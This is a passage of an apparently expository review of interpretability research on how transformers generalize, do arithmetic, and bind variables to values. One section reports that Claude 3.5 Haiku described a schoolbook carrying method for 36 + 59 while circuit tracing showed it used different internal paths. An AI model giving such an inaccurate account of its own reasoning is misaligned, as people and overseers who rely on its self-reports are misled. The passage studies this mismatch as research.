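### Models that generalize and models that do not

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of models that learned the same task and were equally accurate at the training lengths:

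| Task | Layers and heads per layer | Accuracy up to 50 symbols | Accuracy at 101–150 symbols | Program found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | 2 and 4 | 100% | 99% | yes |
| | 1 and 4 | 100% | 0% | no |
| Copying without repeated symbols | 2 and 1 | 100% | 99% | yes |
| | 4 and 4 | 100% | 0% | no |
| Copying in reverse | 2 and 1 | 100% | 99% | yes |
| | 2 and 4 | 100% | 0% | no |

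On eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalized to longer inputs, and the method found programs for all of these models. As in Zhou and colleagues' tests, no model generalized on addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols, and the method found no programs for these three tasks. For 14 of the 17 regular languages, a model generalized, and the method found programs for nine of those 14 models. It found none for the three languages on which no model generalized.

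This is much more direct support for the idea that transformers run short programs than the earlier tests of length generalization, which measured only behaviour. But the contrast is less clear than it appears in the table. The programs had to match the models on inputs of up to 150 symbols, and a model that fails on long inputs may behave erratically there, in ways no short program could reproduce. The researchers therefore took six models that worked well only at the training lengths and tried to match them only at those lengths. Three of the six could then be decompiled. The other three were still too complicated to decompile, even at the lengths where their answers were almost always right.

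Conversely, for five regular languages, a model generalized but the method found no program. The linear layer norm assumption failed in all five. One of them is the flip-flop language, which has no C-RASP program and on which transformers failed in the 2024 study. This time a one-layer model was right on every tested string of up to 150 symbols. So a model that generalizes to three times the training length does not always run a program of the kind the theory describes.

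The random starting weights also affected whether a model generalized. The researchers trained ten copies of a model for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. All ten generalized on some tasks, but only one did on counting. In the task of finding the most frequent symbol, all ten copies yielded the same program, even though pruning had left seven different patterns of connections. The same program can therefore occupy different heads and layers in different networks.

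### When the steps of the formula are present but unused

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a model uses the intermediate results that probes find in it, on a task with a simple textbook formula. The model receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The formula is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod means taking the remainder. For N = 120, B = 7 and D = 1, we divide 120 by 7, round down to 17, and take the remainder after dividing by 7, which is 3.

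Three ten-layer transformers trained on the task averaged 99.8% accuracy on new combinations of numbers and bases. Linear probes could read off every step of the formula. At the position of D, they recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly in the first layer and the quotient N / Bᴰ with high accuracy soon after. The final answer appeared late, at the output positions. The models appeared to compute the formula step by step.

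The next experiment tested whether the output positions received the quotient from the position of D. The researchers ran the model on one problem but replaced what the output positions read from D's position with the corresponding activations from another problem. If this route carried the quotient, a different N or B in the second problem should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only D differed, the model gave the second problem's answer 99.8% of the time. The route therefore carries the value of D and nothing else that affects the answer.

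A search for the most important connections found that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes and combine only there. Probes could recover some of the quotients from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as from trained networks. So part of what the probes detected was not a result of learning.

Darade and Thorat's result rules out one version of the step-by-step account, the one that the probes made most plausible. They do not claim that the model never uses the formula. They did not work out what happens at the output positions, where the model might still do some of the same arithmetic.

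### How far these findings carry over

These studies refute the strongest version of the heuristics view, that networks learn only heuristics. Networks learned the Clock and the bracket-counting program through training, and both work for all or nearly all inputs of their kind. The studies are much weaker evidence about how often large models learn algorithms. Researchers chose most of these tasks because they have short exact solutions, and each network had nothing else to learn. The modular addition network trained on fewer than 4,000 examples, repeated up to 40,000 times, with strong weight decay. Language models learn many tasks at once and train on most of their text only a few times.

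The permutation experiments come closest to realistic conditions, because some of the models had already learned ordinary language. But Li and colleagues still trained them on permutations for 20 passes through 900,000 sequences. They leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow a situation described in a text.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe an entire language model, because its training data contain so much grammar and factual knowledge. But they think a model could plausibly contain small programs for particular tasks, and they cite induction heads as an example. The toy results suggest that different models may solve the same task differently, so finding an algorithm in one large model would not show that others use it. Arithmetic is a good place to look for small programs in large models, because these models also learn to add, and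 researchers know what several of the possible algorithms would look like inside a network.

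## How large language models add numbers

Addition is a good test because the three views predict different internal workings in a model that answers without writing out steps. A model using the schoolbook method would represent the carried 1, a model using a bag of heuristics would have no intermediate result that the rest of the computation depends on, and a model using the Clock method that small networks learned would represent numbers as points on circles. Several teams have looked for these signs in language models trained on ordinary text.

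### A bag of heuristics, neuron by neuron

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6B), all of which treat a small number as a single token. They identified which parts of the models matter by patching activations between unrelated problems, such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these MLP layers were enough to get the problems right.

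Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Others respond when one operand has a certain property, such as being even, and pass that information to later layers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

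Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points on average, and it did more damage to problems that fit the pattern than to others. Because each problem fits several patterns, accuracy didn't collapse. When the researchers instead identified the patterns a particular problem fits and switched off the 25 best-matching neurons per layer, Pythia's accuracy fell almost to zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen important neurons did much less harm. Pythia depended on the pattern neurons from the earliest training checkpoint at which it could do arithmetic well, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

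These experiments show that the neurons make the right answers more likely, but they provide less evidence about where the neurons get their information. A neuron can be active for results between 150 and 180 only if the model has already estimated the result.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) starts from the vectors that represent numbers. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

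In these models, a number's vector combines a position on a line, which reflects the number's size, with positions on four circles. Counting upward goes once around the circles every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a spiral, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalized helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

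| Numbers per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What the answer must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | a number ending in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The line then rules out 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on a sum and replaced the vector for the first number with one for a different number, reconstructed from nine coordinates (one for the line and two for each circle). They then measured how much this raised the logit of the answer that the new number implied. The full vector for the new number raised it by 8.34 and the reconstruction by 7.21. A reconstruction from nine coordinates found by principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing data, raised it by only 6.13.

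In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 move the two input numbers' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

This account is weakest on how the MLPs combine the two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the Clock's formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, but could not isolate that calculation. The Pizza method also turns two points on a circle into an answer, so finding circles does not show which method the model uses. The account also fits the most accurate of the three models, Llama3.1-8B, less well than the other two. Its vectors for the two numbers follow the helix, but the helix for the sum explains less of its answers.

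The helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry, so the circles offer a better explanation than forgotten carries. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum, over the four circles, of the cosine of its angle from the correct answer, as in the Clock. The correct answer, 95, then scores 4. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score only about 1.1, because they are on the opposite side of the smallest circle from 95. But 85 and 105 match 95 on three circles and are only 36 degrees away on the fourth, so they score 3.8. A little noise could give one of them the highest score.

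### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released the year before. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and then worked out which features influenced which. Haiku splits the problem into parts:

1. Some features record the rough size of each number, and others record its exact value or its last digit.
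2. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "the sum is about 92".
3. On another path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The model has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits.
4. In the last layers, the two results combine to give 95.

The last-digit path does not carry a 1. If "about 92" covers the numbers from 88 to 97, then 95 is the only one that ends in 5, so the rough estimate and the last digit together determine the answer without a carry. This works only if the estimate is accurate to within about five.

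To check the paths, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features. Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The rough-size path was almost unaffected. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the expected 92, which would have the last digit of 6 + 6. The interventions confirm that the paths are largely separate, but not every digit they produce can be predicted.

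The researchers also explain why the intermediate steps are necessary. Suppose a neuron is active when its input is positive, and that input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. If the neuron is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two sums have a positive total. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so it must also be active for at least one of them, although neither equals 5. A neuron therefore can't be active only when the sum is 5 if its input comes directly from the two numbers. The model must first compute narrower features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

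The features come from an imitation of Haiku that reproduced the MLPs' outputs with about 22% error. The tracing also held the attention patterns fixed, so it couldn't show what determines where the model attends.

### How the model explains its answer

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also traced how Haiku produced 95 in this longer conversation, and found the same features as before and no sign of the method it had described.

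The likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations of the schoolbook method, and the model predicts such text best by imitating them. Training adjusted the weights that produce sums only to make the sums right, and nothing required the explanations to match the method those weights use. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence that it used that method, even when the described method is correct.

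Steps that a model writes before it answers are different, because later passes read them and can use them.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts largely overlap for sums like 36 + 59. Nikankin and colleagues would class a neuron that is active for answers ending in 5 as a heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads a position on the circle with ten numbers per turn, and in the Haiku account it would belong to the last-digit path. A neuron for answers between 90 and 100 would likewise read the largest circle and the line, and belong to the path for rough size. Nikankin and colleagues describe what neurons respond to, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the vectors the neurons read, and the Haiku account describes how the results fit together.

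In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the layer, that fall into separate groups. Each group computes the sum for a circle of a different size. The model uses the same neurons to work out which month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses this general method for addition even though its vectors for the months lie on a circle of their own, where it could have added directly on a 12-month clock.

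The Anthropic team found similar reuse. Haiku's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model was about to give the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. This is because the year of publication, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A mechanism that many tasks share resembles a subroutine more than a rule memorized for one type of question.

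The accounts disagree about whether the order of steps matters. The unordered combination that Nikankin and colleagues describe fits the last step, in which the model adds up many contributions to the logits, but not the earlier steps. GPT-J builds a helix for the sum before it reads the answer from that helix, and Haiku must use its table of single digits before it can find the last digit of the sum.

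Some findings also don't fit the circles. Haiku has features for numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, which no simple combination of circles describes. For multiplication by 1.5 in GPT-J, the helix was a worse explanation than the same number of general-purpose coordinates. GPT-J also represents three-digit numbers in a different part of its vector space, so the evidence supports a procedure only for numbers below 100. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that researchers still have no unified explanation of how language models do arithmetic.

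### Where the sum happens, and in which formats

A model that has to add three numbers could add the first two as soon as it reaches the second, and the third later. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3-8B does this by removing most of the ways it can move information between positions. For the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced each token's vector with the average for that token across many other problems, so no position could contain information about the other numbers in the problem. In the next two layers, only the last position could attend to the others. After that, each position could attend only to itself and a marker at the start of the text.

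The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model got right. The model can therefore collect all three numbers at the last position and do the whole calculation there, in about half its layers. It doesn't need to add the first two numbers before it reaches the third.

The same restrictions worked less well on some simpler problems, where the model kept 85% of its correct answers when adding two numbers and 71% when multiplying them. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that the restrictions also fail on word problems and computer code, perhaps because a model has to do more to work out what to add.

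Naganna and colleagues tested whether three Llama 3 models, with about one to eight billion weights, use the same neurons for the arithmetic itself when a problem is written in symbols, as a short story or as Python code. They ranked the neurons by importance separately for each format. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they included less important ones, which suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

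That figure is less decisive than it looks, because the researchers copied activations at the last position from the layers where the answer becomes readable. Those activations may already have contained the finished answer, in which case copying them would repair almost any failure earlier in the model. The experiment does show that the formats share a way of writing out the answer.

### When a model writes one digit at a time

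Nikankin and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to models that split numbers into single digits, as people do. These models write the leftmost digit of the answer first, which is a problem because that digit can depend on a carry from the far right. People avoid this by adding from right to left.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma4-12B adds and subtracts when the result is below 100. They searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream such that swapping the values along them between two problems also swapped the answers. They found 22 directions and divided them into 9 that determine the next digit and 13 that have no direct effect on it.

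The 13 hidden directions hold the rest of the answer. If the answer is 52 and the researchers replace the hidden part with the one for 57, the model still writes 5 but then tends to write 7. The second digit changed as intended in 78% of such cases. So the model computes the whole number before writing the first digit, and keeps the rest for the next pass.

Circles matter much less in this model. The 11 directions that best matched them accounted for only 23% of the effect of all 22, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. The helix is therefore not a universal solution, perhaps partly because this model splits numbers into tokens differently.

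Most of this research concerns two-digit numbers, but *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, which also writes numbers one digit at a time, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model got 86% of the digits right, and most of the wrong ones were off by one. Small classifiers trained on the final layer could usually read off both the sum of a digit's column and the carry from the right.

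Wen and colleagues propose that the model doesn't represent the carry as a whole number. Instead, it estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down. If the columns to the right of the current digit add up to 14 and 11, this quantity is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the carry is 1. If they add up to 9, 9 and 12, it is

9/10 + 9/100 + 12/1000 = 1.002

and the carry is again 1, but only just. A small error in the estimate would make it 0. Wen and colleagues estimate that the model's error has a standard deviation of about 0.05. At that level, the carry would be wrong almost half the time in the second example and practically never in the first. The model's mistakes did cluster around whole numbers, and the predicted curve accounted for 80% of the variation in error rates.

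The pattern of errors would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model looks only one or two columns ahead. Such a model would fail on the same problems, because a carry is close to the threshold when it depends on digits far to the right. An intervention provides better evidence for a continuous carry. When the researchers pushed the model's final-layer vectors toward a higher or lower carry, the digit changed, and a smaller push was enough when the model had already made a mistake near the threshold.

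If Wen and colleagues are right, this model adds long numbers by applying the same calculation at every digit. That makes its method like an algorithm rather than a collection of unrelated rules, but it differs from the schoolbook method, and its limited precision makes it unreliable for some inputs. Nobody has yet traced which heads and neurons carry out the calculation.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

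Comparing two measurements also has a short exact method, which is to convert both to the same unit and see which is larger. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when one quantity was much larger than the other, but their accuracy fell sharply when the two were close.

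The researchers then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the true ratio of the two quantities explained 69% of the variation in its preferences, while two simple cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. For quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true ratio explained 2% and the two cues explained 76%. The cues conflict when the model compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, because the first has the larger number and the second has the larger unit, and the answer depends on which cue has more weight. Changing the model's internal vectors along directions that matched these cues also shifted its answers more effectively than changing them along directions for the converted lengths.

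A model that converted units with some noise would also make most of its mistakes on close comparisons, much as Qwen3-4B makes most of its carrying mistakes near the threshold. But noise wouldn't explain why the mistakes depend on which number or unit is larger, so the evidence for heuristics is stronger for unit comparisons than for addition.

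## Whether large language models bind values to variables

A model can add numbers without using symbols, by representing them as points on circles instead of digits in columns. Variable binding would be better evidence for the symbolic view. To understand "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to link Pete to jam and Ann to pie. It can't have learned these links in training, because they exist only in this text.

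A link between a variable and its value would be symbolic if it had three properties. First, any value could fill any position, so a meaningless string of letters could replace "pie" in "Ann loves pie" just as easily as a real word could. Second, an experimenter could change the link without changing the things it connects, so that Ann is linked to jam instead of pie. Third, later steps would work the same way whatever the values were. Variables in a computer program have all three properties exactly.

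### Labels that mark a pair

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model marks each person and their country with a shared label, called a binding ID, by adding one vector to the activations at "Alice" and "France" and another to those at "Bob" and "Thailand". It then answers the question by finding the country whose label matches Bob's.

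If the model simply adds these labels, researchers can measure the difference between two of them. They average the activations of many countries in second place and subtract the average for countries in first place. The countries themselves cancel out, leaving the difference between the labels. Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should then swap their labels. Feng and Steinhardt did this in a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion weights, and measured how often the model still gave the original answers:

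| Edit | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| swap both | 97% | 99% |
| change both by random vectors | 97% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of labels restored the original answers because the labels matched again. A second edit would not have restored them if the edits had merely damaged the model.

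The labels also do not depend on where the words are. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position codes so that Alice and Bob appeared to have traded places, the answers barely changed. Labels from one task worked in others, and every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families used them. But the researchers also found a question-answering task that models solved in another way.

Adding labels works only because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. In a single vector, France + label 1 + Thailand + label 2 would give the same total whichever label belonged to which country, whereas tensor products would preserve the pairings.

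### Finding one item among twenty

To use a label, the model has to retrieve one member of a pair when given the other. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) calls the general pattern a lookback. The last token of a group gathers information about the whole group, including information that works as an address. A later token forms a pointer that matches this address, and an attention head copies the information stored there. With two or three groups, the pointer mainly records the group's place in the order, such as "second".

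Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this is not reliable in longer lists. They designed pairs of prompts that separate three possible kinds of pointer. In one example, the model reads:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The right answers are tea and pie. The researchers copied the activation at the last position of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer shows what the activation contained:

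| Content of the copied activation | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| the group's place in the order ("second") | jam |
| the person in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| a direct pointer to the answer ("pie") | pie |

Nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights used a mixture of all three. When a two-billion-weight Gemma model was given a list of 20 groups, a group's place in the order determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right place, as if the pointer were to "around tenth" instead of "tenth". The other two signals picked out a single group and mattered more in the middle. A formula that combined all three predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

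The model needs the direct pointer because attention can't draw on later words. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain any information about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a person marked with tea. It has to use "tea" to find a pointer to Tim. A copied activation that produces "pie" could contain the finished answer rather than a pointer, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that a further experiment confirmed the pointer.

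These findings are compatible with the evidence that moving the activations has little effect. A label may encode that a pair came second when the model read the text, and remain unchanged when an experimenter moves the activation elsewhere.

Each way of finding an item has a counterpart in ordinary programs, which can look up an entry by its position in a list or by its name. But a program finds the tenth entry as reliably as the first, and it doesn't need to add up several lookups that may disagree. In this respect, retrieval in language models resembles a set of partly redundant heuristics. It also resembles human memory for lists, which is better for items at the beginning and end.

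### Finding a pattern in meaningless tokens

Binding is useful in a symbol system because rules can refer to the variables and ignore their values. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this in a task with random tokens:

```
iac     ilege   iac
ptest   yi      ptest
ks      ixe     ?
```

The pattern is ABA, so the answer repeats the first token, "ks". Other prompts used the pattern ABB, so the last token had to repeat the second. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on associations between particular words. Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of these problems right after two examples. The researchers propose that it solves them using three kinds of attention heads.

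1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the third token of each example with the two before it and attend to the one that matches. They mainly copy that token's place in the example and not its identity. The second "iac" and the second "ptest" therefore receive the same mark, which means "same as the first".
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt attend to these marked tokens and copy the mark. The model has now predicted that the next token is the same as the first, but not which token that is.
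3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* use the mark as a pointer. They attend to the first token of the unfinished example, "ks", and copy it into the output.

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues used activation patching. They made a second prompt by swapping the first two tokens of every example, so that it began "ilege iac iac" and ended with "ixe ks". This changed the pattern to ABB, but the right answer was still "ks". If an activation contains the abstract mark, copying it from the second prompt into the first should change "same as the first" to "same as the second", and the answer should become "ixe". Copying an activation that contained only the finished answer could not have this effect, because the answer to both prompts is "ks".

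The patches shifted the model's preference towards the predicted token. The effect appeared in early layers at the last token of each complete example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the proposal predicts. To locate the retrieval heads, the researchers used another pair of prompts that had the same pattern but swapped the tokens of the unfinished example. Patching between these prompts had an effect in late layers. Removing the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to nearly zero. When the researchers chose heads at random, they had to remove almost all the model's heads to get the same result.

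Symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads, which match literal tokens. How strongly a head behaved like one kind was almost uncorrelated with how strongly it behaved like the other (a correlation of 0.11). The symbolic heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which are compact representations of a task (a correlation of 0.86). A function vector may therefore represent, at least in part, a pattern over variables.

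The researchers found the same three stages in all nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models they tested. The four GPT-2 models, which are older and smaller, did poorly on the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared when Llama solved letter-string analogies, which involve moving forward or backward in the alphabet, and verbal analogies about synonyms and antonyms.

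But on verbal analogies, the heads that mattered for one relation often did not matter for another. Llama seems to have several partly specialized copies of the same general strategy, whereas a programmer would write one routine that takes the relation as an input.

The marks were also not completely abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of heads carried some information about the specific tokens. A classifier trained to distinguish ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate with another, so part of each output represents the pattern in the same way for different tokens. Later layers may also use the token-specific information, though. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely implements an approximate version of the three stages. They suggested that the token-specific information might explain why language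 models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

This experiment is the best evidence so far that a large model performs an operation on variables, but the operation is very simple. With two possible patterns, the mark only has to distinguish "first" from "second". The compiled network of Smolensky and colleagues needed much more than that to swap strings of different lengths.

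### Replacing a model's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues tested the symbolic view more broadly by trying to describe nearly everything a model's vectors contain about a problem. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps.

1. The researchers decide which fillers and roles are present in each input. In a list of letters, the fillers could be the letters and the roles could be their places.
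2. They train a vector for every filler and role, along with the final linear transformation, so that the tensor product formula reproduces the network's own vectors as closely as possible.
3. They put the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own and check whether it still gives the right answers.

If the roles are places counted from the left, the formula requires the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, to equal the vector for V M Z. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would break this rule, so the formula can easily fail. In small recurrent networks trained to reverse lists, it worked poorly with places counted from the left. When each role combined a letter's place from the left with its place from the right, the formula reproduced at least 99.98% of the answers in every network.

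They then analysed seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12b and Qwen3-14b. For each, they trained a second network to reconstruct a sentence or list from the single vector at the full stop after it. The second network performed about as well with the formula's vectors as with the model's own, or better. The best roles for complex sentences were based on word order, not grammar, even when the second network's task was to produce a grammatical analysis. The vector at a full stop therefore seems more like an ordered list than a syntax tree. Because a separate network decoded the vectors, this part of the study can't show whether the language models use the structure.

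The experiments on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, avoid this problem. The model performed six tasks: working out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, drawing conclusions from syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense and as questions. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for all tokens of the problem, at every layer, with the formula's vectors, leaving only the instructions and worked examples unchanged. Accuracy stayed close to normal on all six tasks, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

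In the formula that worked best, each token's vector describes that token and all the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" is a sum of five filler-role pairs. One pair has "spy" as its filler and a role that means roughly "the subject noun, relative to the object noun".

Because the formula is a sum, researchers can subtract one pair and add another. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and GPT-OSS gave the answer that matched the edited input 90.3% of the time on average. Some edits changed a value, such as replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Among edits that changed a position, moving a letter from one Python list to another worked 95% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase from a sentence's object to its subject worked 89%.

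The researchers could usually change a value by editing only the vector at that token, but to change a position they also had to edit the vectors at later tokens. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in one place and spreads information about its role across the tokens that follow.

### How much the hand-chosen roles contribute

McCoy and colleagues used their own knowledge of each task to choose the roles for GPT-OSS. In arithmetic, for example, a number's role specifies its place in the expression, whether it is negative and which operators come before it. The Python task required 3,771 roles. A program the researchers wrote assigned these roles, so the method may credit GPT-OSS with structure that the researchers supplied.

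The roles may also be more detailed than the ones GPT-OSS uses. If the model doesn't distinguish two of the roles in the formula, the formula can learn the same vector for both and still fit perfectly. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that some tensor product fits the model's vectors, not that theirs is the simplest.

Formulas with more roles have more numbers to adjust, which could help them fit better, but the results don't support this as a complete explanation. At the ends of lists, 12 roles based on position worked better than 301 roles based on the preceding word. For syllogisms, the task-specific roles worked better than a larger set of roles based on word order. In the other five tasks, however, the best set of roles was also the largest.

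On the language tasks, roles based on word order were nearly as good as grammatical ones, so the edits might have changed only a word's place in the sequence. To test this, the researchers compared edits that are identical in word order but not in grammar. In both of these sentences, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place:

- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian. → The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the *popular* librarian.
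- The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian. → The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the *popular* librarian.

If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence would also work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the mismatched one at most 7%. With relative clauses, mismatched edits worked up to 61% of the time, though always less often than matching ones. GPT-OSS's vectors therefore contain grammatical roles that aren't just word order, though they seem to represent word order too.

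A good fit is not evidence of binding. As a control, McCoy and colleagues built a network that gave every filler-role pair its own random vector, so "A in first place" had nothing in common with "A in second place". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this arrangement, and the formula still fitted it well. The formula failed only on pairs that the researchers had left out when fitting it, because a random vector cannot be predicted from the other pairs.

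They therefore repeated this test on the language models. For example, they fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, then tested it on sentences in which it was. If a model doesn't bind words to roles systematically, the formula can at best place the familiar words correctly and arrange the rest at random. It would then be right half the time when an example has two unfamiliar word-role pairs, and one time in six when it has three.

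The formula did far better than this on the full-stop vectors, with some exceptions in the models' first layers, and on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. In the examples used to tune the method, each with two unfamiliar pairs, it was right 94% of the time on syllogisms and 100% on the Python and language tasks, but only 43% on arithmetic, the sixth task. McCoy and colleagues note that noise could hide systematic binding in such cases, but there is so far no good evidence that GPT-OSS systematically binds numbers to places in an expression.

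The formula often generalized only when a penalty during fitting discouraged it from using many dimensions. In three language models, the penalty raised accuracy on unfamiliar pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%. Without the penalty, the formula could learn a separate vector for each pair, as in the random network. The penalty helps the formula find regularities in a model's vectors but can't create those regularities.

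This control best addresses the worry about hand-chosen roles, because the researchers chose the categories but couldn't choose how the model would represent "scientist" as a subject. However, GPT-OSS had probably seen the word in both positions during training, so the test doesn't show that the model could correctly use a word in a position where it had never seen that word.

### Looking up truth values

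Logic problems are another place to look for variables. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The answer is True, but it would be False if B were True. The prompts covered 11 categories of logical rules and required one or two steps of reasoning.

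In all four models, the stated facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the prompt gave the expression before the facts, so it doesn't just follow the order of the text. The models gathered information at the last token of each part, much as in a lookback. In the middle layers, influence over the answer moved from the token that states a truth value to a token that refers to the variable. Chen and colleagues interpret this as attention heads looking up the value bound to the variable.

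These results cover only problems for which a model answered both the prompt and its altered version correctly. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B did so 75% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 38% and Mistral-7B 35%. Independent random guessing would give 25%, so many of the included answers from the two weaker models may have been lucky guesses.

Even where the experiments clearly show a model looking up the two truth values, they don't show how it then computes "or". Two truth values can combine in only four ways, so the model could just as well have memorized the result for each combination, and for a single "or" a memorized table is practically the same as a rule.

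### How close this is to symbols in the strict sense

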